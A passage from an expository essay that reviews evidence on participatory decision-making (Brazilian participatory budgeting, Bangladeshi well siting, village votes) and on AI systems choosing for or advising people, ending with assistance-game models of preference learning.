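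1. City officials divide the city into regions and hold assemblies that any resident can attend. They report on the works approved in earlier years. Residents then discuss what their area needs, list the investments they want and elect representatives.
2. Some of these representatives, the delegates, meet across the city and draw up each region's priorities.
3. Others, the councilors, join officials on a participatory council that sets the criteria for dividing the money. A project's rank in the residents' list counts, but so do the number of people it would serve, the area's poverty and how badly the area lacks the service.
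4. The mayor's team and the council write the investments into the budget proposal, and the city's legislature votes on it.
5. Delegates and councilors follow the works during the year and report faults and delays to the mayor.

Residents have less control than the name suggests. The legislature can reject the proposal, and even an approved budget doesn't oblige the mayor to build everything in it. The programs also generally cover only 5% to 15% of a municipality's total budget (Wampler and Touchton, 2014, *Brazil let its citizens make decisions about city budgets. Here's what happened*).

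Fewer than 1,000 people took part in Porto Alegre in the first two years. Attendance rose to 8,000 in 1992, after the city had started building what residents asked for, and passed 20,000 a year by the late 1990s, still less than 2% of the city's population of about 1.2 million. Participants were poorer than the average resident, although the councilors they elected tended to have more education or income than average.

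### Sanitation and infant deaths

Participatory budgeting spread from 12 Brazilian municipalities in 1989–92 to 169 in 2001–04, with about 27% of the population. Gonçalves followed 3,650 areas, most of them single municipalities, from 1990 to 2004. She compared how spending and infant deaths changed when an area adopted participatory budgeting with how they changed elsewhere in the same years. She adjusted for the mayor's party, the size of the budget and trends within each state.

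| Areas compared | Share of budget spent on health and sanitation | Infant deaths per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,650 areas | 3.3 points higher | about 2 fewer |
| Adopters and non-adopters with similar incomes | 2.0 points higher | about 1 fewer |
| The 228 adopters only | 1.2 points higher | about 1 fewer |

Total spending per person did not rise, so adopters must have moved money from other uses. The fall in infant deaths, 5% to 10% of the 1990 rate, is plausible because dirty water kills many infants, but it is significant only at the 10% level in the two narrower comparisons.

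Gonçalves concludes that the new spending closely matched what residents wanted. The match looks weaker in the one city whose votes she lists. Between 1992 and 2004, Porto Alegre's assemblies ranked housing first in five of the years, paving in four and basic sanitation in three. Municipalities usually count paving under health and sanitation, which supports her conclusion. But adopters spent a smaller share of their budgets on housing and urban services, where residents seem to have wanted more.

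Other researchers have found both smaller and larger effects. In *Voice, Votes, and Resources*, Boulding and Wampler (2010) studied Brazil's 220 largest cities. Cities with participatory budgeting spent a slightly higher share on health and education, but the researchers found little evidence that this improved measured well-being. Touchton and Wampler later studied the 250 largest cities from 1990 to 2008 and found that infant mortality was almost 20% lower in cities that had used participatory budgeting for more than eight years. In *Public engagement for public health*, Touchton and Wampler (2020) again report a substantial reduction, which was larger where the program was well established.

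Sewer networks take time to plan and lay, so an earlier study could easily have missed any benefits that take years to build up. But the cities that kept a program for eight years were not a random sample of those that started one. *Why has Participatory Budgeting Declined in Brazil?* finds that between 1996 and 2016 both adoption and continuation were strongly correlated with a municipality's budget and investment. The cities that kept their programs may therefore have had the money to build sewers even without assemblies.

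All these studies share a weakness because mayors decided whether to adopt the procedure. The areas that adopted it were already richer, more urban and better educated. Following each area over time controls for constant differences, but not for other changes that coincide with the program. For example, a new mayor who cares about poor neighborhoods may start both the assemblies and a sanitation drive, and adjusting for her party would not fully account for that.

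Even if participatory budgeting did save lives, it may not have done so because residents made the decisions. Gonçalves proposes that officials learned what people needed and that residents could check whether officials had delivered it. An optimizer could get much of both benefits by surveying residents and publishing a list of promised works. She also finds that spending on health and sanitation was associated with a larger fall in infant deaths in areas with participatory budgeting, and thinks closer monitoring may be the reason. Perhaps residents also took better care of drains they had voted for. In a large city, however, hardly anyone who used the drains had been to an assembly, so the effect of having chosen could explain little of the benefit there.

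### Programs that did not last

The works that participatory budgeting paid for will probably outlast the procedure itself. In *The Rise, Spread, and Decline of Brazil’s Participatory Budgeting*, Wampler and Goldfrank describe it as in steep decline and close to disappearing from Brazil, where it began. *Why has Participatory Budgeting Declined in Brazil?* attributes this to changes in fiscal law that left municipalities with less money to invest. Residents' decisions then produced fewer results, and the Workers' Party lost interest in promoting the procedure.

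*Political effects on the discontinuation of participatory budgeting in municipalities* (Azevedo, Cardoso and colleagues, 2022) adds that economic crises left assemblies with less to decide, and that participation achieves little if nobody carries out the projects people choose. *Changing Urban Movements Repertoires Following the Erosion of Porto Alegre's Participatory Budgeting* mentions new political leaders and new party strategies as further causes.

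A mayor can introduce participatory budgeting without the legislature's consent, and her successor can drop it just as easily, so residents had decision control only as long as mayors found it useful to share. Once the money has run out, an assembly is not much different from a hearing that has no effect on decisions.

### Three ways to place a well

An experiment in Bangladesh provides better evidence on cause, because researchers randomly assigned villages to different ways of deciding. Arsenic contaminates most wells in the study regions, Gopalganj and Matlab. The NGO Forum for Public Health offered villages up to three safe wells each if they raised about 15% of the cost within 12 weeks. The main results cover 107 villages where drilling was feasible. In *When Does Community Participation in Decision-Making Improve Outcomes?*, Habib, Madajewicz and Tompsett (2023) report how much the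 share of households using safe drinking water rose compared with villages that got no program.

| Who chose the sites | How they decided | Rise in use of safe water |
|---|---|---|
| The organization's staff | Staff gathered information in the village, then announced sites that nobody could change | 14 points |
| Residents, without rules | The village had up to two weeks to decide in any way it liked | 15 points |
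| Residents, with rules | A public meeting, with required representation for women and the poor, had to reach consensus | 27 points |

The gain was 80% to 90% larger when residents decided under the rules than when they decided without rules or when staff decided. Resident control without rules achieved almost nothing more than staff control. Even in the top-down villages, residents had some control because they could refuse to pay for a well.

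According to *Community Participation in Decision-Making* (Madajewicz, Tompsett and Habib, 2017), an earlier draft on the same experiment, staff in the other villages used public land whenever they could because they knew that a rich family might take over a well on its own land. Public land is scarce in Bangladeshi villages, and many of the sites were inconvenient. People had to walk farther, and these villages got slightly fewer wells, though that difference could be due to chance.

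Where residents decided without rules, small groups of influential people, usually men, tended to make the decision in private. One person often paid the village's whole share of the cost, and people who had contributed nothing then felt uncomfortable using the well. Madajewicz and colleagues think it was a coincidence that these problems did about as much harm as the staff's poor choice of sites.

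Under the rules, residents had to bargain. They agreed to put wells on the land of neighbors they trusted to share them, or got landowners to promise in front of the village that others could use the wells. Use of safe water also rose among people who did not use the new wells. Madajewicz and colleagues suggest that these people had withheld their consent until somebody let them use an existing safe well.

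The researchers also considered whether the way the village decided made residents accept the project more readily or trust the organization more. They found no sign that this explained the differences. The advantage apparently came from better sites and wider access, which are part of q. If making the decision also made people keener to use a well, the effect was too small to detect alongside these improvements.

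### Why the rules helped only some villages

The average combines very different results from the two regions. The rules doubled the program's effect on safe water use in one region and made hardly any difference in the other. This contrast could be due to chance (p = 0.067). If it is not, something about the villages must have mattered, because the same staff ran the same procedures for the same kind of project in both regions.

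Habib and colleagues used machine learning to look for characteristics of the villages where the rules helped most. These villages tended to be less cohesive and to have had less safe water beforehand. The predictions were not very accurate, perhaps because the sample was small or because a survey can't identify the one resident who is willing to speak up.

Their explanation is that objecting to a powerful family has downsides, so people do it only when they have enough to gain. Suppose a rich household lives at one end of a village and ten poorer households live at the other. In numbers invented for illustration, a household gains 10 points from using a safe well, loses 4 if it has to walk to the far end, and loses 1 if it lets neighbors onto its land.

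If the rich household is selfish, it will want the well on its own land and keep everyone else out. It then gets 10 points and the others get nothing. If the well goes on the land of a poorer household that is willing to share it, all eleven households benefit, and the village's total is

11 × 10 − 4 − 1 = 105 points.

Under the consensus rule, any household can block the private well. A poorer household gains 9 or 10 points by doing so, and will object unless it expects the rich family to punish it by more than that. Now suppose the village's old wells are fairly safe, so a new one is worth only 5 points. An objector can then gain at most 5 points, so a milder threat is enough to prevent objections.

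This fits what happened in the quarter of villages where the rules worked worst. Use of safe water barely rose there, although these villages had built as many wells. The wells were badly placed, or elites had captured them. In the most successful quarter, use rose by 50 points, and residents were more likely to call the decision fair.

The organization's costs were about the same under the rules as under the top-down approach, though residents had to give up more time. Since the rules rarely seem to have made matters worse, they were probably worth trying even in villages where they did not help. The final survey took place no more than about two years after the wells went in, so how long the advantage lasted is unknown.

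### Who keeps the project in repair

In *Can good projects succeed in bad communities?*, Khwaja (2009) directly measured the upkeep of 132 irrigation channels, roads, small power plants and other projects in 99 communities in Baltistan, a mountainous region of northern Pakistan. The projects were about eight years old on average. The government or an aid organization had helped build them, but only the community was responsible for maintaining them. Floods, landslides and temperatures from −20°C to 40°C can wreck a neglected project within a year, so a project's condition is a good indication of how well people have looked after it.

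Each project's score, roughly from 0 to 100, averages its physical condition, how much of its purpose it still serves, and how much of the necessary maintenance people carry out. Khwaja combined residents' reports with visits by survey staff and engineers. He also asked how much the community had taken part in each decision about the project. These included non-technical decisions, such as which project to build and the rules for using it, and technical ones, such as its design and scale.

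| Effect on the upkeep score of 10 points more participation in | Two projects in the same community | All 132 projects |
|---|---|---|
| Non-technical decisions | 5.5 points higher | 3.0 points higher |
| Technical decisions | 3.8 points lower | 1.8 points lower |

The estimates in the middle column come from 33 communities with two suitable projects each. Khwaja tested whether, within each community, the project whose non-technical decisions had involved more people was in better condition. Leadership, wealth and trust among neighbors affect both projects, so their effects largely cancel out. A comparison between communities could mislead, because one with a good leader might both hold more meetings and repair its roads more often. Khwaja also adjusted for each project's type, age, complexity and several other features.

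This method can't remove differences between the two projects themselves. A village may have both held more meetings about its irrigation channel and repaired it more often because everyone depended on it. The sample is also very small for so many adjustments, and both estimates are significant only at the 10% level. The estimates for all 132 projects are more precise and are in the same direction, but they don't adjust for unmeasured differences between villages.

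People might also wrongly remember having more say in projects that turned out well. Khwaja checked this by comparing members of the same community. Those who thought a project was in better condition did not report having more say in the decisions, which makes this explanation unlikely. Such false memories would also have hidden the harm from participation in technical decisions.

In Khwaja's account of that harm, a good design takes effort from the outside agency's engineers, and they have less reason to make that effort if residents may overrule them. The harm can therefore occur even if villagers don't design bad channels. Decisions about use and management depend more on what residents know and are willing to do, so residents should have more influence over those.

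If deciding made people feel responsible for a project, a say in its design should also improve upkeep. The negative estimate suggests that any such effect is too weak to make up for a worse design. The positive estimate for non-technical decisions does not prove that c exists either. If a village picks an irrigation channel because its fields are dry, it would have had good reason to maintain the channel even if someone else had chosen it.

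Participation was not the most important influence on upkeep. Extensions of existing projects scored 42 points higher than new ones, and projects started by the aid organization scored 24 points higher than those started by the government. Participation seemed to help less in unequal communities. Khwaja suggests that a few people may speak for everyone in those communities, which would fit the private meetings in Bangladesh.

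### More satisfaction with the same project

An experiment in Indonesia changed how villages chose projects but left the projects themselves largely the same. Olken (2010), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, randomly assigned 49 villages to choose proposals for a development program by meeting or by plebiscite, a direct vote open to all adults. Each village proposed one general project and one project that only women chose. About 48 people attended a typical meeting, many of them officials or neighborhood heads. An average of 807 people, or 79% of those eligible, voted in the plebiscites.

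Plebiscite and meeting villages chose similar types of general project. Roads and bridges made up 59% of the winning proposals in plebiscite villages and 61% in meeting villages. But plebiscite villagers were much happier with the result. Across both kinds of project, the share who said the choice matched their wishes was 21 percentage points higher than in meeting villages, and the share who expected to benefit was 18 points higher. People in plebiscite villages were also 17 points more likely to say they would contribute labor, money or food if the project went ahead.

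Plebiscites moved women's projects toward poorer hamlets and general projects toward smaller, more central ones, so Olken adjusted for the type of project, whether it was in the respondent's own hamlet, and whether it was the one the respondent had wanted. This reduced the gap in willingness to contribute from 17 points to 10, so most of the effect seems to come from the vote itself. The pattern of satisfaction supports this, since men and women were both happier with the general project, on which both had voted, but only women were reliably happier with the women's project.

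That is some of the best field evidence that taking part has an effect even when the project is nearly the same. But the effect may come more from having a say than from having control, because one vote among 800 almost never decides the outcome. Promising to help is also easier than doing a day's work, and Olken's study ended before construction began, so it can't show whether people kept their promises or looked after what they built.

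Beath, Christia and Enikolopov (2013), in *Direct Democracy and Resource Allocation*, ran a similar experiment in 250 Afghan villages. Half of the villages held a secret-ballot referendum. In the other half, an elected council called a public meeting and then made the final decision. Council members dominated these meetings. About half of the members gave an opinion, compared with one in eight of the village men who attended and one in twenty of the women.

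Villages that held referenda were less likely to prioritize the projects that male or female elites had wanted beforehand. Their choices were not measurably closer to what ordinary men had wanted, and the researchers had not asked a random sample of women what they wanted. Still, in a survey about a year after work on the projects began, men and women in referendum villages were more satisfied with their leaders and the local economy.

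Beath and colleagues took villagers' greater satisfaction as a sign that elites had been serving themselves at the meetings. In the published version of the study, however, Beath, Christia and Enikolopov (2017) found no systematic evidence that projects chosen by referendum had a larger impact, which weakens that interpretation. Villagers may have valued the vote itself, or been glad to see elites lose influence. Either would be a real benefit, but measures of water supply or crop yields wouldn't capture it.

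In both experiments, villagers made the decision under every procedure. The results therefore show what happens when many residents decide instead of a few, but they are weaker evidence about what happens when residents replace an outside optimizer.

### Matching the decision to the people who make it

The Bangladesh program divided decisions much as Khwaja's results support. Engineers made sure each site was technically suitable and tested the water, while residents in two of the three groups chose among the suitable sites. The residents' most useful knowledge was about each other, because a well helps the village only if the landowner lets people in.

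An outside planner can't easily get that knowledge by asking. The staff did collect information before choosing sites, but a landowner who wants a private well has good reason to promise to share it. More data about soil or walking distances would not expose a false promise, but his neighbors might expose it at a meeting where they can block the site, if they need the water enough to risk offending him.

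Residents have no such advantage in deciding how thick a channel wall should be. They have some advantage in choosing between a road and a clinic, but an official could learn most of what an assembly would reveal from a careful survey. The case for a binding vote is stronger when residents must supply the labor or do the repairs. If Indonesian villagers meant what they said, a vote could then bring in help that a survey would not.

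Olken estimates that casting a ballot took about ten minutes, while attending a meeting took about three hours. But voters can choose only among the options already on the ballot. In Indonesia, the women's projects that won plebiscites went to poorer hamlets but were closer in type to what village elites preferred. Olken suspects that elites had more influence over the proposals from those hamlets. If so, poorer women would have needed a larger part in drawing up the ballot as well as a vote.

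## What happens when AI systems choose for people

The optimizers in the evidence so far were mostly doctors, employers, officials and simple computer rules. Researchers have now tried large language models, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in similar roles. Hardly any of their experiments compare all three arrangements: an AI that decides, an AI that recommends, and a person who decides alone. Most record how accurate people were or what they thought of the AI at the time, and few check later whether anyone carried out the decision.

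### Goals that an AI wrote

In *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) recruited 470 American adults who had not made New Year's resolutions for 2026 and asked each of them to write about the past year. They then randomly assigned some to write three goals for themselves and the rest to retype, word for word, three goals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had drawn from what they wrote. Both sets of goals were meant to be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound (SMART). Two weeks later, 332 of the participants reported what they had done.

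| | Wrote their own goals | Got the AI's goals |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist score (1 to 5) | 3.70 | 4.69 |
| Felt that the goals were their own (1 to 7) | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| Commitment (1 to 7) | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| Goals reflect what they truly want (1 to 7) | 6.30 | 4.92 |
| Acted on at least two goals | 72.8% | 46.6% |

The AI's goals scored much higher on the checklist, but people acted on them much less. The gap in action was 26 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16 to 36 points based on the published counts. People also remembered the AI's goals less well, although those goals contained more numbers and deadlines to remember.

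This gap includes the match effect, m, as well as the choosing effect, c, because the two groups had different goals. The AI never asked people what they wanted to achieve. It had only a short account of their year, and many people evidently got goals they would not have picked. Some people may also have written down things they were already doing, which would make their goals easy to act on. Few products would forbid users to edit the AI's goals. A fairer test of c would have the AI write several goals for everyone, then compare people who picked from the list with people who were given the ones they had ranked highest.

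Chi and colleagues think the cause is *psychological ownership*, the feeling that something is one's own. In their data, it statistically accounts for nearly all of the difference in commitment, while the checklist score accounts for none. As with autonomous motivation, the problem is that the researchers randomized who wrote the goals, not how people felt about them. Someone who dislikes a goal will probably also say it isn't hers.

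The loss of ownership was about 55% larger among people with little confidence in their own abilities than among people with a lot. Chi and colleagues point out that people with little confidence are the most likely to ask an AI for help.

Results are less discouraging when the AI helps people set their own goals, but the AI seems to add little. Chi and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with an AI coach made more progress over two weeks than people with no support, but not more than people who completed a written questionnaire that prompted similar reflection. In *Bloom* (2025), an exercise-coaching trial, a standard activity score rose by 334 points among people whose program included a language model and by 346 among people whose program did not.

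### Advice that people may refuse

People seem more willing to act on an AI's suggestions when they can reject them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75% later said they had followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, participants were asked two weeks after the conversation, and the figure was still 60% for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations.

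Luettgau and colleagues found that the advice produced no lasting gain in well-being compared with merely chatting with the AI. Two weeks is a short time for a career decision to improve someone's well-being, so the advice may have been better than this result suggests. But the trial gives reason not to treat high uptake as a sign of good advice.

The influence of advice is easier to measure when people are allocating money. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products. Each employee then saw an aggressive or a conservative recommendation from an AI and could revise their allocation. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into the final portfolios. For example, if one recommendation had put 20 percentage points more into shares than the other,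 the final portfolios would have differed by about 7 points.

Most people (81%) changed something, and nearly all of them moved toward the advice, but only about halfway. Savers therefore keep much more of the decision than they usually do under automatic enrollment, but they get only part of any improvement the advice offers. The advice probably does offer some improvement. According to MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice*, Choukhmane found that following AI advice would bring people's saving, spending and investing closer to the recommendations of standard economic models, though the AI was poor at adjusting spending after a change in income.

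Adding a short reason to the pension recommendation made no detectable difference. Giving a reason did help in Latham and Erez's joint experiments, but the experimenter also encouraged participants in person, and participants then had a task to work at. Reallocating an imaginary pension takes a minute and no persistence, so an explanation had little chance to increase people's effort.

People can also think highly of an AI adviser without changing what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a real donation with a chatbot or another person, or had no discussion. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree). Donations did not differ among the three groups.

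These studies provide little evidence about whether the effects last. The experiments on goals and on personal advice followed up after about two weeks and relied on people's own reports. Others measured only intentions. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025), people faced a personal decision with help from AI-generated versions of their future selves, then reported how firmly they meant to follow through. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) comes close to the comparison of interest here, since it compares AI recommendations with evidence that people explore for themselves, but the task is spotting themes in text and the outcomes are accuracy and bias.

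### Handing over decisions in ordinary use

Outside experiments, people decide for themselves how much to hand over to AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for ones that could lead people to form false beliefs, make moral judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

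A small AI model first discarded conversations where none of this could come up, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest on four levels, from none to severe. For judgments, someone who regularly asks the AI to rule on right and wrong is a moderate case, and someone who systematically leaves moral questions to it is a severe one. For actions, someone who hands over significant but isolated decisions is a moderate case, and someone who hands over many decisions in different parts of life is a severe one. More than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human rater's.

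Sharma and colleagues describe what they measured as *potential* because one can rarely tell from a transcript what a person values. By their definition, handing over a decision isn't harmful if the result fits the person's values, just as a patient loses nothing by relying on a doctor who acts in her interest.

Severe cases of each kind of handover occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, including the potential for false beliefs, compared with under 1% of conversations on software development. Typically, a user who handed over an action asked what to say to a partner or relative, got a complete message, and apparently sent it unchanged.

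About 270 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.018%) contained signs that someone had actually acted against their own values. Many of these users had sent a message the AI drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found no such signs for moral judgments. They regard these figures as a lower bound, since people who regret a message later have little reason to tell the chatbot.

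In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Conversations with signs that people had acted, or judged, against their own values were rated well below average. That contrast is partly built in, because regret counted as one of those signs. Still, it suggests that approval at the time is a poor guide to whether people will later be glad they handed over a decision.

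The study has no comparison group, so it can't show that handing over the decision caused the regret. People also regret breakup messages they wrote themselves. Sharma and colleagues looked at single conversations and didn't follow the same people over months. Other companies' chatbots may also behave differently.

### Does deciding together work?

On tasks where researchers can measure performance, people and AI deciding together have on average done worse than whichever of the two is better at the task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, compare their latest results with a review they published in 2024, which mostly covered older systems that classify or predict. In that review, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person and the AI (g = −0.23).

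The average combines two opposite results. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that people and AI together did better than either alone when the person was stronger (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54).

Some invented numbers show how a weaker partner can drag down a stronger one. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and the person 60%. If she overrules the AI in a quarter of cases, without any knack for spotting its mistakes, the pair is right in

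0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 60 = 82.5%

of cases. That is a great improvement for her and a loss compared with the AI alone.

Generative AI, which produces text or images and can hold a conversation, has not changed this pattern so far. The new review covers 420 papers on such systems, and AI agents did the searching and data extraction. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 of the 1,955 results include a test of the AI alone, and those results vary widely. The review includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it offers little evidence about the models of late 2026. If those models are more often the stronger partner, we would expect larger losses from combining, given the earlier split.

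Conversation may be an exception. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analyzed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with an AI they could talk to. People alone were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o alone 71%, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by about 24 percentage points, which put them ahead of GPT-4o alone, and working with Llama raised it by 16. People also improved on questions that the AI could not answer by itself, so they were not just copying its answers.

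Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to older experiments in which people saw an AI's advice and explanation but couldn't reply. In those experiments, people with AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. Being able to question an adviser may therefore matter a good deal. But the two sets of experiments used different tasks and AI systems, and nobody randomly assigned people to either converse with the AI or only read its advice.

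Problems seem to start when a person has to decide whether to believe the AI. Two other arrangements look promising. In the new review by Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) notes that gains are well documented when a formula combines the independent judgments of a person and an AI.

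These studies measure things such as accuracy, speed or creative quality, not how well a decision suits the person who has to live with it. If a patient is choosing between a drug that may cause weight gain and one that may cause insomnia, the better choice depends partly on which side effect she minds more. An AI that does better alone on medical questions may still need her to tell it that. The PETRUSHKA tool for antidepressants divides the work this way.

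### When AI does the schoolwork

Mill warned that people who never choose get no practice in choosing. Education research can test this roughly, because schools can later examine students without the AI. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 2026), a review from the Stanford AI Hub for Education, found strong evidence on cause and effect in only 52 of 1,686 papers. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026), Education Week's article on the review, reports that nearly all the promising uses came with caveats.

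Students were more likely to learn when AI helped them understand new material than when it produced their work for them. In Brazil, undergraduates who used AI finished a presentation faster but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. American college students who used AI mainly to draft their essays wrote better essays with it, but lost that advantage when they later wrote without it. Other students who used ordinary chatbots to study unfamiliar material did better on tests taken without AI. But several studies of AI tutors found no benefit over existing materials, and the essay finding comes from an exploratory analysis of how students happened to use the tool.

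Walker and colleagues also found that students often enjoyed learning with AI more without learning more. In some studies, gains persisted on tests three days to a week later, but another found no reliable overall improvement on a delayed test, and there is no good evidence yet on longer periods. These results support Mill only by analogy, because writing an essay is different from choosing a treatment. But they make it plausible that someone who lets an AI make every decision of a certain kind will be worse at making such decisions without it.

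### Fairness, explanation and appeal

Research on procedural justice suggests that people will accept an optimizer's decision if they are properly heard and given an explanation. In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019) tested a similar idea with groups that used an algorithm to divide goods among their members. Explaining the standard of fairness behind the division did not by itself make the division seem fairer. Showing how each person's share was determined had mixed effects, because some people then noticed inequalities they had missed. Letting the group adjust the division consistently made it seem fairer.

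That result suggests that control matters more than explanation, the opposite of what the fair-hearing view predicts. But the study was a small laboratory experiment with little at stake, and the people adjusting the division were also talking to one another, so their discussion may explain part of the result.

The right to appeal seems to help less than one might expect. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (2020), Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios compared several ways for users to contest a content moderation decision and found that none made the process seem fairer than having no appeal. One reason, suggested by the title, may be that people expect the company to do what it wants whether or not they appeal.

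### Speaking and voting for a group

AI can also help a group decide without deciding for it. *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024) describes an AI mediator that Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues built at Google DeepMind. Members of a small group each write their opinion on a political question. The system drafts several group statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and puts forward those likely to win broad support. Members then criticize the leading statement, and the system revises it.

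Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterward. Members have a voice when they write and criticize, and some control when they rank, but the AI has real authority over the wording, which can matter a great deal in politics. The statements were not binding, so the experiments measured whether groups agreed, but not whether they would keep to their agreements.

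An AI *proxy* votes in a person's place. *LLM Voting* (Joshua Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared votes by language models with people's votes in an experiment modeled on participatory budgeting in Zurich. The order of the projects on the list affected the models' votes, and their choices risked making the collective result less diverse. Telling the models more about the person they stood for brought their votes closer to people's own. The experiment used 2023 models, and newer ones may predict votes much better.

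A similar loss of variety appears when AI agents shop for people. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) compared what 348 people picked from catalogs of 150 films, books or podcasts with what AI agents picked, and reports that using agents made choices less distinctive and less diverse. This may matter little to people with ordinary tastes, but a village with an unusual need, such as a footbridge that only a remote hamlet would use, could lose a lot if its proxies all voted like the average villager.

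Even if an AI proxy predicted people's votes perfectly, its choices might not produce the extra cooperation that sometimes follows a vote. In the voting experiments at Brown, supporters of a fine cooperated less when a computer imposed it than when the group had voted it in, even if they knew that others wanted it too. Studies of proxies have tested how well the proxies predict votes, but not whether people obey the rules or maintain the projects that result.

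### Would the human findings carry over?

People might respond differently to AI because there is no human superior to resent. In the lottery experiments, people would pay only about half as much to choose for themselves when the alternative was a coin toss as when it was another participant. If much of what people dislike is being subject to another person's will, they should object less to a program. Yet Ferreira and colleagues found that principals were as reluctant to delegate to software as to a person. The people who got goals from GPT-5.2 also had no human superior to resent, and they still did much less. Resentment may matter less with AI, but the drop in effort doesn't seem to depend on it.

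Replacing a person with an AI could also make outcomes worse, because people are sometimes motivated by their relationship with whoever chose for them. Some Asian American children worked hardest on puzzles they thought their mothers had picked, and a patient may take her pills partly to avoid disappointing her doctor. It is unclear how much of this motivation an AI can provide, though the AI coach that did no better than a questionnaire did give people some sense of being accountable to someone.

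The strongest reason to expect AI to do better is that its advantage in quality may be much larger than any doctor's or employer's. In the earlier example, m + c came to 5 points, so an AI whose pick was 15 points better would easily produce the better outcome. AI seems most likely to do better where the option works without the person's help, as a pension fund does. A goal, by contrast, works only if someone acts on it, and the goals that scored far higher on the checklist had worse results. The checklist was a poor measure of q, which depends on what happens when a person receives the option. Exercise plans and most psychotherapies are more like goals, and drugs with unpleasant side effects fall somewhere between goals and pension funds.

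An AI can also influence the preferences it is supposed to serve. A chatbot can argue with people, while a default savings rate can only suggest what is normal. If a chatbot persuades a patient to want the better cream, she gets the match effect as well, but it could also persuade her to be satisfied with a worse one. Or it may agree with whatever she already thinks. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research in which AI advice was more sycophantic than advice from people, and exposure to such advice changed how people felt about their relationships.

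Training does not reliably correct this. Companies often train chatbots with a *preference model*, a program that scores replies by how much people are likely to prefer them. Sharma and colleagues gave one such model sets of up to 32 replies to prompts that invited Claude to take over a judgment or a decision. Picking the highest-scoring replies did not much change the share in which Claude took over.

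This influence makes the effects of AI choices hard to measure with the methods that worked for doctors. In the trial of treatments for post-traumatic stress disorder, patients stated a preference after all watching the same videos. If they had instead discussed the treatments with the AI that was going to choose for them, the AI would have partly shaped the preference they stated. Asking them before the discussion would avoid that, but they would then answer without the kind of information the videos provided.

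## How much AI systems should decide for people

Whether an AI system asks people what they want, recommends something or acts on its own depends on the aim its designers gave it. The main proposals are that it should satisfy people's preferences, follow standards that those affected could agree on, or increase what people can do for themselves. These aims treat the match effect, m, and the choosing effect, c, differently.

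### Learning what a person prefers

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed that an AI system should try to satisfy a person's preferences while remaining uncertain about what they are. Researchers now call their model an *assistance game*. *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines it as a game in which a human and an assistant interact to maximize a shared reward. The human knows what produces the reward, and the assistant must learn this by asking her or watching her.

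Suppose an acne app can prescribe cream A, with a quality of 53, or cream B, with a quality of 50. A patient scores 4 points higher if she gets the cream she prefers, and the app estimates that she is equally likely to prefer either. If it prescribes A without asking, she scores 57 if she wanted A and 53 if she wanted B, an average of 55. If it asks first, it can give A to a patient who wants A (57) and B to a patient who wants B (54), an average of 55.5. Asking raises the average by half a point, so the app should ask if the burden of answering is smaller than that, but it would never ask if it put the probability that she preferred one of the creams at 100%.

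Early assistance games were tiny, with goals such as collecting lemons. *AssistanceZero* uses a building game similar to Minecraft, with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a human and an assistant to both learn, through repeated interaction, to act almost as well as possible.

An assistant that learns from behavior also needs a theory of how preferences lead to choices. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common one, in which the chance that someone picks an option is proportional to

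e^(β × value of the option).

The number β sets how reliably people pick what is best for them. When one of two options is 4 points better, people pick it 98% of the time if β is 1, but only 60% if β is 0.1. The model allows for random mistakes but not systematic ones. If an employee stays at a 3% default savings rate out of inertia, an assistant using this model would treat that as evidence that she wants to save 3%.

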